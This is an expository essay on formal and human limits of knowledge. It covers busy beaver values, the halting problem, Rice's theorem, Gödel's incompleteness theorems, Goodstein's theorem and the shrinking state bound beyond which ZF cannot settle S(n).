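# Formal Limits on Knowledge and Limits of the Human Mind

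## What a limit on knowledge is, and whom it binds

A limit on knowledge is a reason why some knower cannot come to know something. People have long argued about such limits, often without distinguishing between limits of very different strength. In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond told fellow scientists that they did not know the ultimate nature of matter and mind and never would. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert answered that mathematics, at least, contains no permanent unknowns. Since the 1930s logicians have proved theorems about the limits of proof and computation, physicists have found limits in the laws of nature, and philosophers have asked what a human brain might be unable to understand. Only a few of these limits would apply to every possible knower.

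A Turing machine is a very simple model of a computer, and its states are roughly the lines of its program. S(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state Turing machine can take if it starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. Nobody knows the value of S(1000), but it is a definite whole number, because there are only finitely many 1000-state machines, and at least one of those that stop runs as long as any other.

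The other unknown is the full content of the proof that S(5) is 47,176,870, a result established in 2024 by an online group, the Busy Beaver Challenge. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof goes through 181,385,789 machines and settles whether each one stops. No person has gone through all those cases one by one, which would take about 345 years at one minute per case, day and night.

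In both cases there is a definite answer that no human mind holds. But a computer has already worked through every case for S(5), and a person who lived long enough could do the same. Neither speed nor long life would help in the same way with S(1000). BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* puts the present boundary at 215 states. From there on, ZF, a list of axioms on which mathematicians can build nearly all of mathematics, cannot prove the value of S(n), provided that ZF proves no falsehoods. Adding the axiom of choice, which turns ZF into the standard list ZFC, does not help.

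A claim that something "cannot be known" is incomplete unless it specifies the question, the knower, the method and the resources. The question matters because a single value can be computable when the whole function is not. For any single number, including S(1000), there is a trivial program that prints it, even if nobody can tell which program that is, but no program can print S(n) for every n it is given. The method matters because a proof that ZF cannot settle S(1000) leaves open whether stronger axioms could.

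### Machines, proofs and statements

An algorithm is a finite list of definite instructions that anyone can follow without judgement or luck. Long multiplication is one. A Turing machine makes the idea exact. It has a tape of squares, endless in both directions, each holding a 0 or a 1; a head that stands on one square at a time; and a finite number of states. At each step the current state and the symbol under the head together fix what to write, which way to move and which state comes next, or else they tell the machine to halt. Aaronson (2020), in *The Busy Beaver Frontier*, gives this two-state example:

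| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | halt |

The machine starts in state A on a tape full of zeros. It writes a 1, moves right and switches to state B. There it reads a 0, writes a 1, moves left and returns to A. It then reads the 1 it wrote first, leaves it unchanged, moves left and switches to B. It reads a 0, writes a 1, moves left and returns to A. It reads another 0, writes a 1, moves right and switches to B, where it reads a 1 and halts. That makes six steps, and no two-state machine that halts takes more, so S(2) = 6. Other machines never halt. For example, a machine whose only instruction on reading a 0 is to write a 1, move right and stay in the same state will keep moving right along a blank tape forever.

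In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proposed what is now called the mathematical Church–Turing thesis. According to the thesis, some Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following an algorithm with unlimited time and paper. It is a thesis rather than a theorem because nobody can prove that the informal notion of "following an algorithm" matches a formal one. The evidence for it is that Church's definition, Turing's and every general-purpose programming language since cover exactly the same calculations, and that nobody has found a counterexample. The thesis applies only to calculation by following rules. The physical Church–Turing thesis is the separate claim that no physical process can calculate more than a Turing machine can.

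A formal system is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. For example, a simple system might have the axiom "0 is even" and the rule "if n is even, then n + 2 is even". Applying the rule twice proves that 4 is even. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Adding the axiom "7 is even" would make the example system unsound, but it would still be consistent because it cannot prove any statement of the form "n is not even". Every sound system is consistent, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true. In systems that include ordinary logic, a single contradiction is enough to prove anything, so such a system is consistent exactly when it cannot prove 0 = 1.

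A Π1 statement (read "pi-one") is a claim that every whole number has some property that a computer can check case by case. The usual example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5). Checking cases one at a time could refute the conjecture but never prove it. Every Π1 statement is equivalent to the claim that a particular program runs for ever. For Goldbach, Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that tries the even numbers in turn and halts only if it finds a counterexample. The claim that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13, is not Π1 as it stands, because no single number would be a counterexample that a computer could recognise.

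The consistency of a formal system is also a Π1 statement, because a program can list all the proofs in the system and halt if it finds one of 0 = 1. The boundary of 215 states comes from a machine that does this for ZF.

### Five kinds of limit

We can tell whom a limit binds by changing the knower and seeing whether the limit changes. For example, we can start with a person who wants to go through all the cases behind S(5), then replace them with stronger knowers one at a time.

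A computer gets through the cases easily, so the obstacle was *human-specific*, meaning that it came from how human minds are built and a different mind could lack it. Slow reading is a mundane example. A more dramatic one would be cognitive closure, the idea that a type of mind may be unable to form the concepts needed to understand something.

Nobody knows S(6), but even its known lower bounds are too large for a computer to write out in ordinary decimal digits. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that someone who carved a digit into every atom in the cosmos would run out of atoms before making measurable progress. This is a *resource limit*, which binds any knower with a given amount of time, memory and energy, and moves when that amount grows. Here the amount would have to exceed everything the visible universe contains, and at that extreme resource limits begin to merge with physical ones.

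A *physical limit* is one that the laws of physics impose on every knower in our universe. No signal travels faster than light, so nobody on Earth can learn today what happened this morning on a star a hundred light years away, even with a bigger brain or a better telescope.

A knower free of physical limits, with endless time and memory, still could not calculate S(n) for every n if it worked by an algorithm. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the function in 1962 as a simple example of one that no algorithm computes, and the Church–Turing thesis extends the result from Turing machines to every step-by-step method. This is a *computability limit*. The limit does not bind a Turing machine with an oracle, an imaginary device that reports at once whether any ordinary Turing machine stops. Such a machine could compute S(n). But Aaronson points out that machines with oracles have their own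 longest runs, which grow too fast for any machine with the same oracle to compute.

Some limits on knowledge apply to every possible knower. Nobody can point to an idea that never occurs to anybody, because pointing to it requires having the idea. The example is the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's, and René van Woudenberg finds it convincing in *Ignorance*, his review of Rescher's book of the same title. Denying a *logical limit* like this one leads to contradiction. But the wording determines whom such a limit binds. *What Science Cannot Know* (Theopolis Institute, 2014) quotes a passage in which Rescher writes instead of "an idea that will never occur to any human being". A Martian could have that idea and know that no human ever will, so this version limits only humans.

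The test needs care when the question mentions the knower. Van Woudenberg takes another example from Rescher, in which a computer is asked whether its next answer will be negative. It cannot answer correctly, because "yes" is not a negative answer and "no" is. A bystander who knows the machine's program may well know what it will reply, but she is stuck in the same way when asked about her own next answer. Every knower faces a version of the question, so a fair test has to change the question along with the knower; otherwise the limit would seem to bind only the computer.

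Formal limits are logical and computability limits that have been proved. They often apply more to a method than to a person. Aaronson proves that any single sound theory whose proofs a computer can check can determine S(n) for only finitely many n. Determining further values requires new axioms, and no algorithm can find the right ones in general, because if one could, S would be computable. He leaves open whether, for each n, some stronger axioms would be enough. So there is a proven limit on determining S(1000) from ZF, but no theorem shows that nobody could ever know the number.

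A long failure to solve a problem does not establish a formal limit. In 1963 Radó called the prospects for finding the busy beaver value S(4) "entirely hopeless at present", but Allen Brady published a proof that S(4) = 107 in 1983. In 1990 Brady himself predicted that nobody would ever prove S(5) = 47,176,870, and a proof came 34 years later. Both judgments were about single values of S, so the theorem that no algorithm computes all of S did not support them, though it may have made them sound more reasonable than they were.

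### Four things a limit can block

Someone who calls a question unanswerable may mean that nobody can have the right answer, that nobody can prove it, that nobody can know it is right, or that nobody can understand why it is right. The history of S(5) shows that these are different claims.

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. No other five-state machine runs longer before stopping, but this went unproved for 35 years. In 2020 Aaronson conjectured that none did, with good reason, because nobody had found a longer-running one in three decades. Whether he knew it was true depends on whether one requires proof for mathematical knowledge, as most mathematicians do.

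A proof also does not guarantee that others can know it is right. Brady's argument for S(4) left a set of machines that he studied in long printouts and judged, "to the author's satisfaction", would never stop. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev released a program that he said settled all but 43 of the five-state machines, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal that other people could hardly check. The 2024 proof avoids this difficulty because it is written for Coq, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a formal argument. A reader who trusts Coq can know that S(5) = 47,176,870 without following any of the cases. Trusting Coq is still an assumption, but a much smaller one than trusting Georgiev's program.

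Understanding is harder to define. One reasonable standard is having a reason short enough to hold in mind and general enough to apply to new cases. People have met this standard for some individual machines. For instance, the collaborators recognised that one hard-to-analyse machine counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence. Another machine runs in a seemingly chaotic way for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it falls into a loop. No one has given a short reason for the value of S(5) as a whole, only the finding that every other five-state machine either stops within that many steps or never stops.

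People can also understand how a machine behaves before they know whether it stops. The Russian-language news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) describes a Gemini-based system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge that found rules governing 11 six-state machines and proved them correct in Lean 4, another proof assistant. Each rule covers many steps at once, so a person can describe concisely what the machine does. It is still unknown whether any of the 11 ever stops.

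The formal limit on S(1000) is that ZF cannot prove its value. Someone with a compact enough notation could still name the right number by luck, but no argument from ZF could confirm the guess.

### Rescher's classification

Rescher's *Unknowability*, the best-known earlier attempt to sort limits on knowledge, gives four main reasons why some facts cannot be known. "Developmental unpredictability" means that nobody can foresee ideas not yet invented, so Aristotle could not have wondered about quantum electrodynamics. "Verificational surdity" concerns facts that follow from no general principle, and "ontological detail" refers to the endless particulars of real things. "Predicative vagrancy" covers descriptions, such as "an idea that never occurs to anybody", that fit something although nobody can say what.

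These headings sort ignorance by its source rather than by whom it binds. Predicative vagrancy can limit every knower, but modern physicists do not share Aristotle's ignorance of quantum electrodynamics. A second scheme, in Rescher's *The Reach of Ignorance* (2009), comes closer. It separates facts that nobody happens to know from facts that nobody can know, and contingent ignorance from necessary ignorance. But Rescher uses "contingent" in two senses. At one point it covers what people are too lazy or incompetent to find out, such as (presumably) what Caesar had for breakfast on the day he died. A few pages later it covers whatever the workings of the world prevent people from finding out, such as when an unstable atom will decay, and he calls ignorance of that sort physically necessary.

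In his review, Van Woudenberg corrects some of this by asking who the knower is. Rescher counts the outcome of a coin toss as inevitably unknown, but Van Woudenberg replies that the supermind imagined by the mathematician Laplace, which knows every force on the coin, would know how it lands. He therefore adds a class between contingent ignorance and what is unknowable in itself, consisting of things unknowable to agents of a certain sort or with certain cognitive capacities. Whatever is unknowable in itself is also unknowable to humans, but not everything unknowable to humans is unknowable in itself.

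This test also changes the knower, but in one large jump instead of several small ones. Van Woudenberg often compares humans with an all-knowing mind, and at one point with God, who might know even how a truly random event would turn out. By that comparison, nearly every limit on humans falls into the middle class, including both slow reading and the speed of light. A knower that is faster and cleverer than any person, but still obeys physics and still computes, would escape the limit of slow reading but not the speed of light. The test shows this difference only if it includes knowers well short of God.

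## Undecidable problems

A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every case correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program, started on a given input, eventually stops or runs forever. Turing proved a closely related theorem in 1936, and the version about halting became standard in the 1950s.

If a program eventually stops, running it for long enough will show this. But if it is still running after a year, it may stop tomorrow or never, and waiting longer may not show which. A method that solves the halting problem would also have to recognise, in a finite time, every program that never stops.

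### Why no algorithm solves the halting problem

The proof assumes that a complete method exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes the text of any program P and any input x. H always finishes, and it outputs "halts" if P stops on x and "loops" if P runs for ever.
2. The text of a program is a string of symbols, so it can itself serve as an input. H must therefore give a correct output even when P's input is P's own text.
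3. Use H to write a new program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P stops on its own text. If H outputs "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H outputs "loops", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have output "loops", which is wrong. If D runs for ever, H must have output "halts", which is also wrong.
5. Either way H fails on D, so H is not the complete method that step 1 assumed. No such program exists.

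By the Church–Turing thesis, no step-by-step method can solve the halting problem. The problem is still undecidable when limited to Turing machines that start on a blank tape. For any program and input, there is a machine that writes the input on its tape and then runs the program, so a method for blank tapes would also solve the general problem.

The proof shows that every method fails on some program, but that program can differ from one method to another. For any single program, either the trivial algorithm that always outputs "halts" or the one that always outputs "loops" is right. An algorithm also exists for any finite list of programs, because a table of the right answers counts as one. Finding the table may be extremely hard, but the halting theorem does not rule it out.

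People can sometimes solve a case that defeats a particular method. Consider a program weaker than H that never gives a wrong output but sometimes runs forever without giving any. If D is built from this program in the same way and run on its own text, either output would be wrong, so the program gives none and D runs forever. Anyone who knows that the program never gives a wrong output can therefore infer that D never stops, and can add this case to the program as a special rule. The improved program then has a new D of its own, on which it gives no output.

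### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice published a much broader result in 1953 about properties of what a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a program outputs 7 for at least one input. Given any Turing machine M, we can write a program that ignores its input, runs M on a blank tape and then outputs 7. This program has the property exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that could always detect the property would solve the halting problem. The general proof replaces "output 7" with the behaviour of some program that has the property in question. (If a program that never outputs anything already has the property, the argument runs on the opposite property instead.)

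Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as its length, or of its first million steps, which a computer can check by running them. It also allows proofs about particular programs, and programmers do prove that individual programs are correct. An automatic checker can be useful without ever being wrong if it may output "don't know". Language designers can also avoid the halting problem by permitting only programs that are certain to stop, though this excludes some useful ones.

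### The spectral gap

A question in physics can be undecidable when it concerns a system that can imitate a Turing machine. In 2015, Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf described such systems to show that no general algorithm can determine whether a modelled material has a spectral gap. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift a material from its lowest energy state to the next one. It affects how the material behaves near absolute zero, and some changes of phase occur where it closes.

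Their model is a square grid of quantum particles in which each particle interacts only with its neighbours, by the same rule everywhere. For every input to a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program), they construct an interaction rule. If the machine halts on that input, the grid keeps a gap as it grows without limit, and if the machine runs for ever, it has none. An algorithm that could tell from any interaction rule whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

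The result needs an infinite grid. A finite grid has a finite list of energy levels, which a computer could calculate given enough time and memory, and it can imitate only finitely many steps of the machine. Physicists can therefore still measure the gap in a piece of metal. But the theorem undermines the usual practice of calculating the gap for larger and larger grids and extrapolating, because a grid can look gapless up to some enormous size and then have a gap, and no algorithm can bound that size in advance. The construction also uses particles with a huge number of possible states and interactions tuned to exact values. No one knows whether any natural material comes close to such a case.

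### From S(n) to the halting problem

The Busy Beaver function S(n) is the largest number of steps that any halting n-state Turing machine takes when started on a blank tape. No algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem. To find out whether an n-state machine halts from a blank tape, we would compute S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it had not halted by then, it never would.

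If some computable function f were always at least as large as S, we could also solve the halting problem by running each n-state machine for f(n) steps. Therefore no computable function can stay above S, not even a tower of exponentials. Conversely, anyone who could solve the halting problem could compute S(n) by listing the n-state machines, discarding those that never halt and running the rest to the end.

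For any given number of states n, there are finitely many machines, so the theorem does not rule out determining whether each one halts. A five-state machine needs ten instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. Each instruction is either "halt" or one of 20 combinations of a symbol to write, a direction to move and a next state. That gives 21¹⁰ machines, or 16,679,880,978,201.

### How the collaborators proved S(5)

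Blanchard and colleagues reduced this number to 181,385,789 by filling in instructions only when a machine needed them. They started with a nearly empty table, ran it until it reached a missing instruction, and then made one new machine for each way of supplying it. This avoids counting machines separately when they differ only in state names or in instructions they never use. The exact figure became known only with the proof, because whether a partly filled machine ever reaches a missing instruction is also a halting question.

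Machines that halt were easy to identify, because a modern computer can quickly run 47,176,870 steps. For the others, the collaborators wrote programs called deciders, each of which can determine, for a large family of machines, whether they halt. Most of the deciders look for a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine cannot leave. A configuration consists of the tape's contents, the head's position and the machine's state. If such a set exists, the machine never halts. For example, one machine starts in state A, and whenever it reads a 0 in that state, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in state A. A suitable set for this machine is all configurations in which it is in state A, with only 0s under the head and to its right. The starting configuration, with its blank tape, is in the set, each step leads to another configuration in the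 set, and none of them halts.

One technique of this kind, which Georgiev had devised for his 2003 program, settled slightly more than 99.87% of the machines left after a simpler test for loops. No decider could settle the last thirteen machines, so each needed its own proof that it never halts. The proof for one of them, Skelet #17 (named after Georgiev's online handle), is nearly 7,000 lines long in Coq.

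Tristan Stérin founded the project in 2022, and at first its members checked one another's work by hand. A decider needed a written proof of correctness, and another contributor had to reproduce its results independently. In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a Coq proof of the whole argument, including the list of machines, so nobody has to trust that the collaborators found every machine. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, reports that Marcelo Fornet used the AI system Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean in July 2026. Proofs for the last two machines were complete by 25 July. The translation follows the same argument, so it mainly guards against a fault in Coq.

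In 1990, Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of S(5). His pessimism was reasonable, because until the proof was finished, nobody could rule out that the halting of some five-state machine depended on an unsolved problem in number theory. Proving the value would then have required solving that problem first.

### S(6) and Antihydra

The fear behind Brady's prediction has come true for six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* traces the known lower bound for S(6) from 436 steps in 1964 to more than 8 quadrillion in 1990. In June 2025 mxdys found the current record holder, which shows that S(6) is greater than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. The double arrow stands for a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰, or a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. The bound is a tower of tens whose height is a second tower of tens, and the height of that second tower is a third tower of eight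 tens.

This growth comes from a fairly simple cycle, as Shawn Ligocki, another of the collaborators, explains in a comment on Aaronson's *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* (2025). The record machines apply a fast-growing operation to a number and test its remainder on division. They halt for one particular remainder and otherwise repeat the cycle. In the five-state champion the operation is roughly multiplication. An earlier six-state champion used exponentiation, and the latest one uses the tower operation. Nobody can run these six-state machines to the end, so people prove rules that skip vast numbers of steps and use them to calculate when the machines stop.

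A single halting machine is enough to establish a lower bound on S(6), but finding its exact value requires determining whether each six-state machine halts. In June 2024 the collaborators recognised that one of the unsettled machines, now called Antihydra, starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down, to produce the sequence 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, .... A counter starts at 0, rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd one. The machine halts if the counter ever drops below zero. After the eight numbers above, the counter is at 10.

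Antihydra almost certainly never halts. If each number in the sequence were randomly odd or even with equal probability, the counter would rise by half a point per step on average. The chance of it ever falling below zero from a value of b would be about 0.618 to the power b + 1, which is less than one in 10²¹ when b is 100. But the sequence is not random, and nobody knows how to prove that it never produces enough odd numbers to bring the counter below zero. The difficulty resembles that of the Collatz conjecture, which has been open since the 1930s. The conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1.

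The collaborators call such machines cryptids. BusyBeaverWiki lists several that almost certainly run forever and several that almost certainly halt, though far too late for anyone to observe. It gives another a 3 in 5 chance of falling into an endless repeating pattern and a 2 in 5 chance of halting. This evidence can make someone nearly sure of an answer without bringing a proof closer. It also doesn't suggest that a proof is impossible, and nobody has shown that ZF cannot settle Antihydra.

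The number of unsettled six-state machines is falling quickly, from 1,458,704 in May 2023 to 608 on 30 October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki. These figures count machines as one when settling either would settle the other; without that grouping, the October figure is 1,303. The collaborators removed 391 machines from the list in September and October 2026, more than in the previous eight months, and BusyBeaverWiki credits much of September's progress to AI solvers. But the remaining machines include the cryptids, so S(6) could stay unknown even if only a handful of machines are left. More than 15 million seven-state machines are still open.

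### Conjectures as machines

Antihydra is a machine that turned out to contain a hard problem. People can also build a machine from a known problem. One example is a 25-state machine that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Its construction has been verified in Lean.

Anyone who knew S(25) could, in principle, settle Goldbach's conjecture by running this machine for S(25) steps and checking whether it had halted. In practice, S(25) is far too large for that. But any proof of the value of S(25) would have to account for this machine along with all the others, so it would also have to settle the conjecture. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would not give the value of S(25), because it would deal with only one of an enormous number of 25-state machines.

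The Riemann hypothesis takes more work to encode, because it concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers and says, roughly, that the primes are spread out as evenly as they can be. It does not look like a claim that a computer could check case by case. But mathematicians have found equivalent claims that are. Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is true exactly if every whole number n above 1 satisfies

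σ(n) < H + e^H × ln H,

where σ(n) is the sum of the numbers that divide n, and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32, so the inequality only just holds. A program can test one n after another and halt if it finds a violation.

The 744-state machine for the Riemann hypothesis searches in the same way for a violation of a different inequality. According to Geek News Central's *The Unreadable Proof #1888* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026. If that proof is correct, the machine runs for ever. BusyBeaverWiki also notes a September 2026 preprint by Joseph M. Shunia that presents a 120-state machine for the same purpose. Blanchard and colleagues mention that 15 states are enough for a conjecture of Paul Erdős about powers of 2, so a proof of the value of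 S(15) would have to settle that conjecture too.

Because of these encodings, a general method for solving the halting problem would settle every Π1 statement in mathematics, with no new ideas needed for each one. The halting theorem rules out such a method, but it does not show that any particular conjecture is unprovable.

### What a stronger reasoner gains

Undecidability limits every knower whose reasoning an algorithm could carry out, including any AI that runs on ordinary computers, however capable it is. This holds even for an AI that keeps rewriting itself. If it starts from a fixed program and receives nothing from outside, the original program and all its later versions together form a single algorithm, which has a D of its own. Random choices do not remove the limit either. If a program that tosses coins gave the right answer more than half the time in every case, an ordinary program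 could work through the possible tosses and output the answer that more than half of them lead to.

A machine with an oracle for the halting problem would escape the halting theorem, but a similar theorem applies to machines with that oracle. For instance, Aaronson's *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* defines a function related to the Busy Beaver function S that no algorithm can compute, even with access to every value of S. The halting theorem covers only algorithmic reasoners, so it does not settle the disputed question of whether human reasoning goes beyond algorithms.

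A superhuman AI might settle all 608 open six-state machines, including Antihydra, and then determine S(7), since no known theorem forbids either. Better ideas would help it more than faster hardware, because running a machine for longer cannot show that it never halts. But if the AI reasons by algorithm and never asserts anything false, Aaronson's result about sound theories applies to it too, and it can determine S(n) for only finitely many n, though a stronger reasoner may determine more of these values than a weaker one.

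## Gödel's incompleteness theorems and unprovable truths

The logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about formal systems in 1931. Hilbert had hoped to find one system that would settle every mathematical question, and to prove by elementary means that it was consistent. Gödel showed that no such system exists, even for questions about whole numbers, and that even a powerful system cannot prove its own consistency.

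The first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system that can prove the result of every finite calculation with whole numbers. For each such system, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system neither proves nor refutes. Robinson arithmetic, a short list of axioms about addition and multiplication, is strong enough to qualify. Gödel's proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.

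Each of the conditions is necessary. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so it leaves none undecided. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, proves or disproves every statement it can express. The set of all true statements about whole numbers also leaves none undecided, but it is not a formal system, because no computer can check whether a given statement belongs to it.

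### Deriving the first theorem from the halting problem

If a sound formal system can verify finite calculations and a program can list its proofs, some truths about Turing machines are unprovable in it. Suppose the system could prove, for every machine, either that it halts or that it never halts. A program could then solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until it found the one about a given machine, since a sound system proves only truths. No program can solve the halting problem, so there is some machine for which the system proves neither. That machine never halts, because if it did, the system could prove this by verifying the finite record of its run. The statement that this machine never halts is therefore true, but the system cannot prove it.

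This argument assumes that the system T is sound. Rosser's version assumes only that T is consistent, and uses a program R similar to the program D from the halting proof.

1. Given the text of a program P, R searches through T's proofs for one that P outputs 0 when run on its own text, or one that it does not.
2. If R finds a proof that P outputs 0, R outputs 1. If R finds a proof that P does not output 0, R outputs 0.
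3. Now run R on its own text. If it outputs 1, T contains a proof that R outputs 0. But R's run is a finite calculation, so T also proves that R outputs 1, and T is inconsistent.
4. If R outputs 0, T contains a proof that R does not output 0. T also proves, from the run, that it does, so T is again inconsistent.
5. So if T is consistent, R runs forever, and T proves neither that R outputs 0 nor that it does not.

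### The second theorem

The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This theorem requires slightly more arithmetic than the first, but Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers, including mathematical induction) is more than sufficient.

The proof carries out the five steps above inside T. They are elementary, so T can prove the statement "if T is consistent, R runs forever". If T could also prove its own consistency, it could prove that R never outputs 0. But step 5 shows that a consistent T cannot prove that R never outputs 0.

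Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is not a reason to doubt a system that cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency, so such a proof would not be reassuring. The theorem damaged Hilbert's programme because he wanted to justify strong systems using weaker ones. If a strong system cannot prove its own consistency, no system contained in it can prove that consistency either.

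Consistency also does not guarantee that a system's axioms are true. If ZF is consistent, the axiom "ZF is inconsistent" is false, but adding it to ZF creates no contradiction. A contradiction would amount to a proof in ZF that ZF is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

### When unprovable means true

If a Π1 statement such as Goldbach's conjecture is false, some number is a counterexample, and checking that number is a finite calculation. Any system with basic arithmetic can therefore refute a false Π1 statement. So if a sound system of this kind can neither prove nor refute a Π1 statement, the statement is true.

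If someone showed that ZF cannot settle Goldbach's conjecture, they would have shown that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Their proof would have to use assumptions beyond ZF. As a reader named Fergus explains in a comment on Aaronson's 2025 post about S(6), an inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that ZF cannot prove some statement also shows that ZF is consistent.

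The argument works only for Π1 statements. If ZF could not settle whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, we could not infer the answer from that. The same is true of the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that ZFC can neither prove nor refute.

### Goodstein's theorem

Every statement is provable in some system, since a system can take it as an axiom. A more interesting case is a statement that one standard system cannot prove but another can, using axioms that mathematicians already accept for other reasons. One example is Goodstein's theorem, which Reuben Goodstein published in 1944.

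A Goodstein sequence starts with a whole number, such as 4, written using powers of 2, with any exponents written in the same way, so 4 = 2². Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives 3³ − 1 = 26. Written using powers of 3, 26 is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2. Changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives 41, and the next steps, with 5, 6 and 7, give 60, 83 and 109. Goodstein's theorem is that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. Starting from 3, the sequence goes 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it takes a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

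The proof uses ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal is ω. The proof assigns an ordinal to each number in the sequence by replacing the current base with ω, so that 4 becomes ω^ω, 26 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, and 41 becomes ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1. Changing the base from 3 to 4 leaves the ordinal the same, because ω replaces either one. Subtracting 1 makes the ordinal smaller. A sequence of ordinals that keeps getting smaller must end after finitely many steps, so the original sequence must reach 0.

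In 1982, Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris proved that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. Peano arithmetic can prove that every decreasing sequence of ordinals below a tower of ωs of any one height must end, but it cannot prove this for all heights at once. It can also prove that Goodstein's theorem implies the consistency of Peano arithmetic, so by the second incompleteness theorem it cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. ZFC proves the general claim about ordinals, and Goodstein's theorem follows easily.

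Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence reaches 0 for any particular starting number, but it cannot prove the single statement that the sequence reaches 0 for every starting number. That statement is not Π1, because a computer could never recognise a sequence that goes on forever, so its unprovability alone would not have shown that it was true.

### How close the limit lies

Gödel's unprovable statements are about formal systems themselves, so they leave open whether ZF can settle every simple statement. Aaronson proposes measuring simplicity by the number of states in a Turing machine. He writes that this is not quite the same as naturalness but is at least definite. The question then becomes what the smallest n is for which ZF cannot prove the value of S(n).

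Upper limits on this number come from machines that search ZF's proofs for a contradiction. Suppose such a machine has n states and ZF proves that S(n) equals some number k. Then ZF can prove that the machine is still running after k steps, and therefore that it never halts. This would prove that ZF is consistent, so if ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(n). The same holds for every larger n, because adding unused states to the machine does not change what it does.

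The smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of S(n) is at least 6, because the Busy Beaver Challenge has proved the value of S(5). That proof uses Coq (now renamed Rocq), which is a stronger system than ZF, but BusyBeaverWiki notes that ZF could reproduce everything the proof uses. To raise this bound to 7, someone would have to prove the value of S(6) in ZF, which would also settle whether the Antihydra machine halts.

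The upper limit has fallen a long way since the first one, in 2016. These are the main steps that BusyBeaverWiki lists:

| States | Date | Who found the machine | Linked formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | none |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | none |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none |
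| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Rocq, by Ketchersid with Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Rocq, with GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq, with Claude |

Yedidia and Aaronson could not design such a large machine by hand, so they wrote a programming language, Laconic, and software that translates it into Turing machines with as few states as possible. Their early versions had roughly 400,000 states. Most of the reduction came from having the machine first write a program on its tape and then run it with a small built-in interpreter. The 7,910-state machine tests a combinatorial statement by the logician Harvey Friedman instead of searching ZF's proofs directly. Its link to ZF depends on a result of Friedman's that has no published proof.

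O'Rear removed this dependence with a 5,349-state machine that searches directly for a contradiction, as Aaronson reported in *Three announcements*. He then reduced it to 1,919 states, and later to 748. Riebel wrote the first careful account of the 748-state machine in his bachelor's thesis and removed three more states. Wade's machine leaves out regularity, one of ZF's axioms, which is safe because ZF without regularity is consistent exactly when ZF is.

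Mistakes in these machines are hard to detect by running them, because a correct machine runs forever if ZF is consistent, and so does a faulty one stuck in a loop. A formal proof that the machine halts exactly when ZF is inconsistent rules out such mistakes. In 2025 Blanchard and colleagues still described the results for 636 and 432 states as awaiting verification, and BusyBeaverWiki links formal proofs only for the last three machines. The earlier bounds no longer need checking because the verified bound of 215 implies them.

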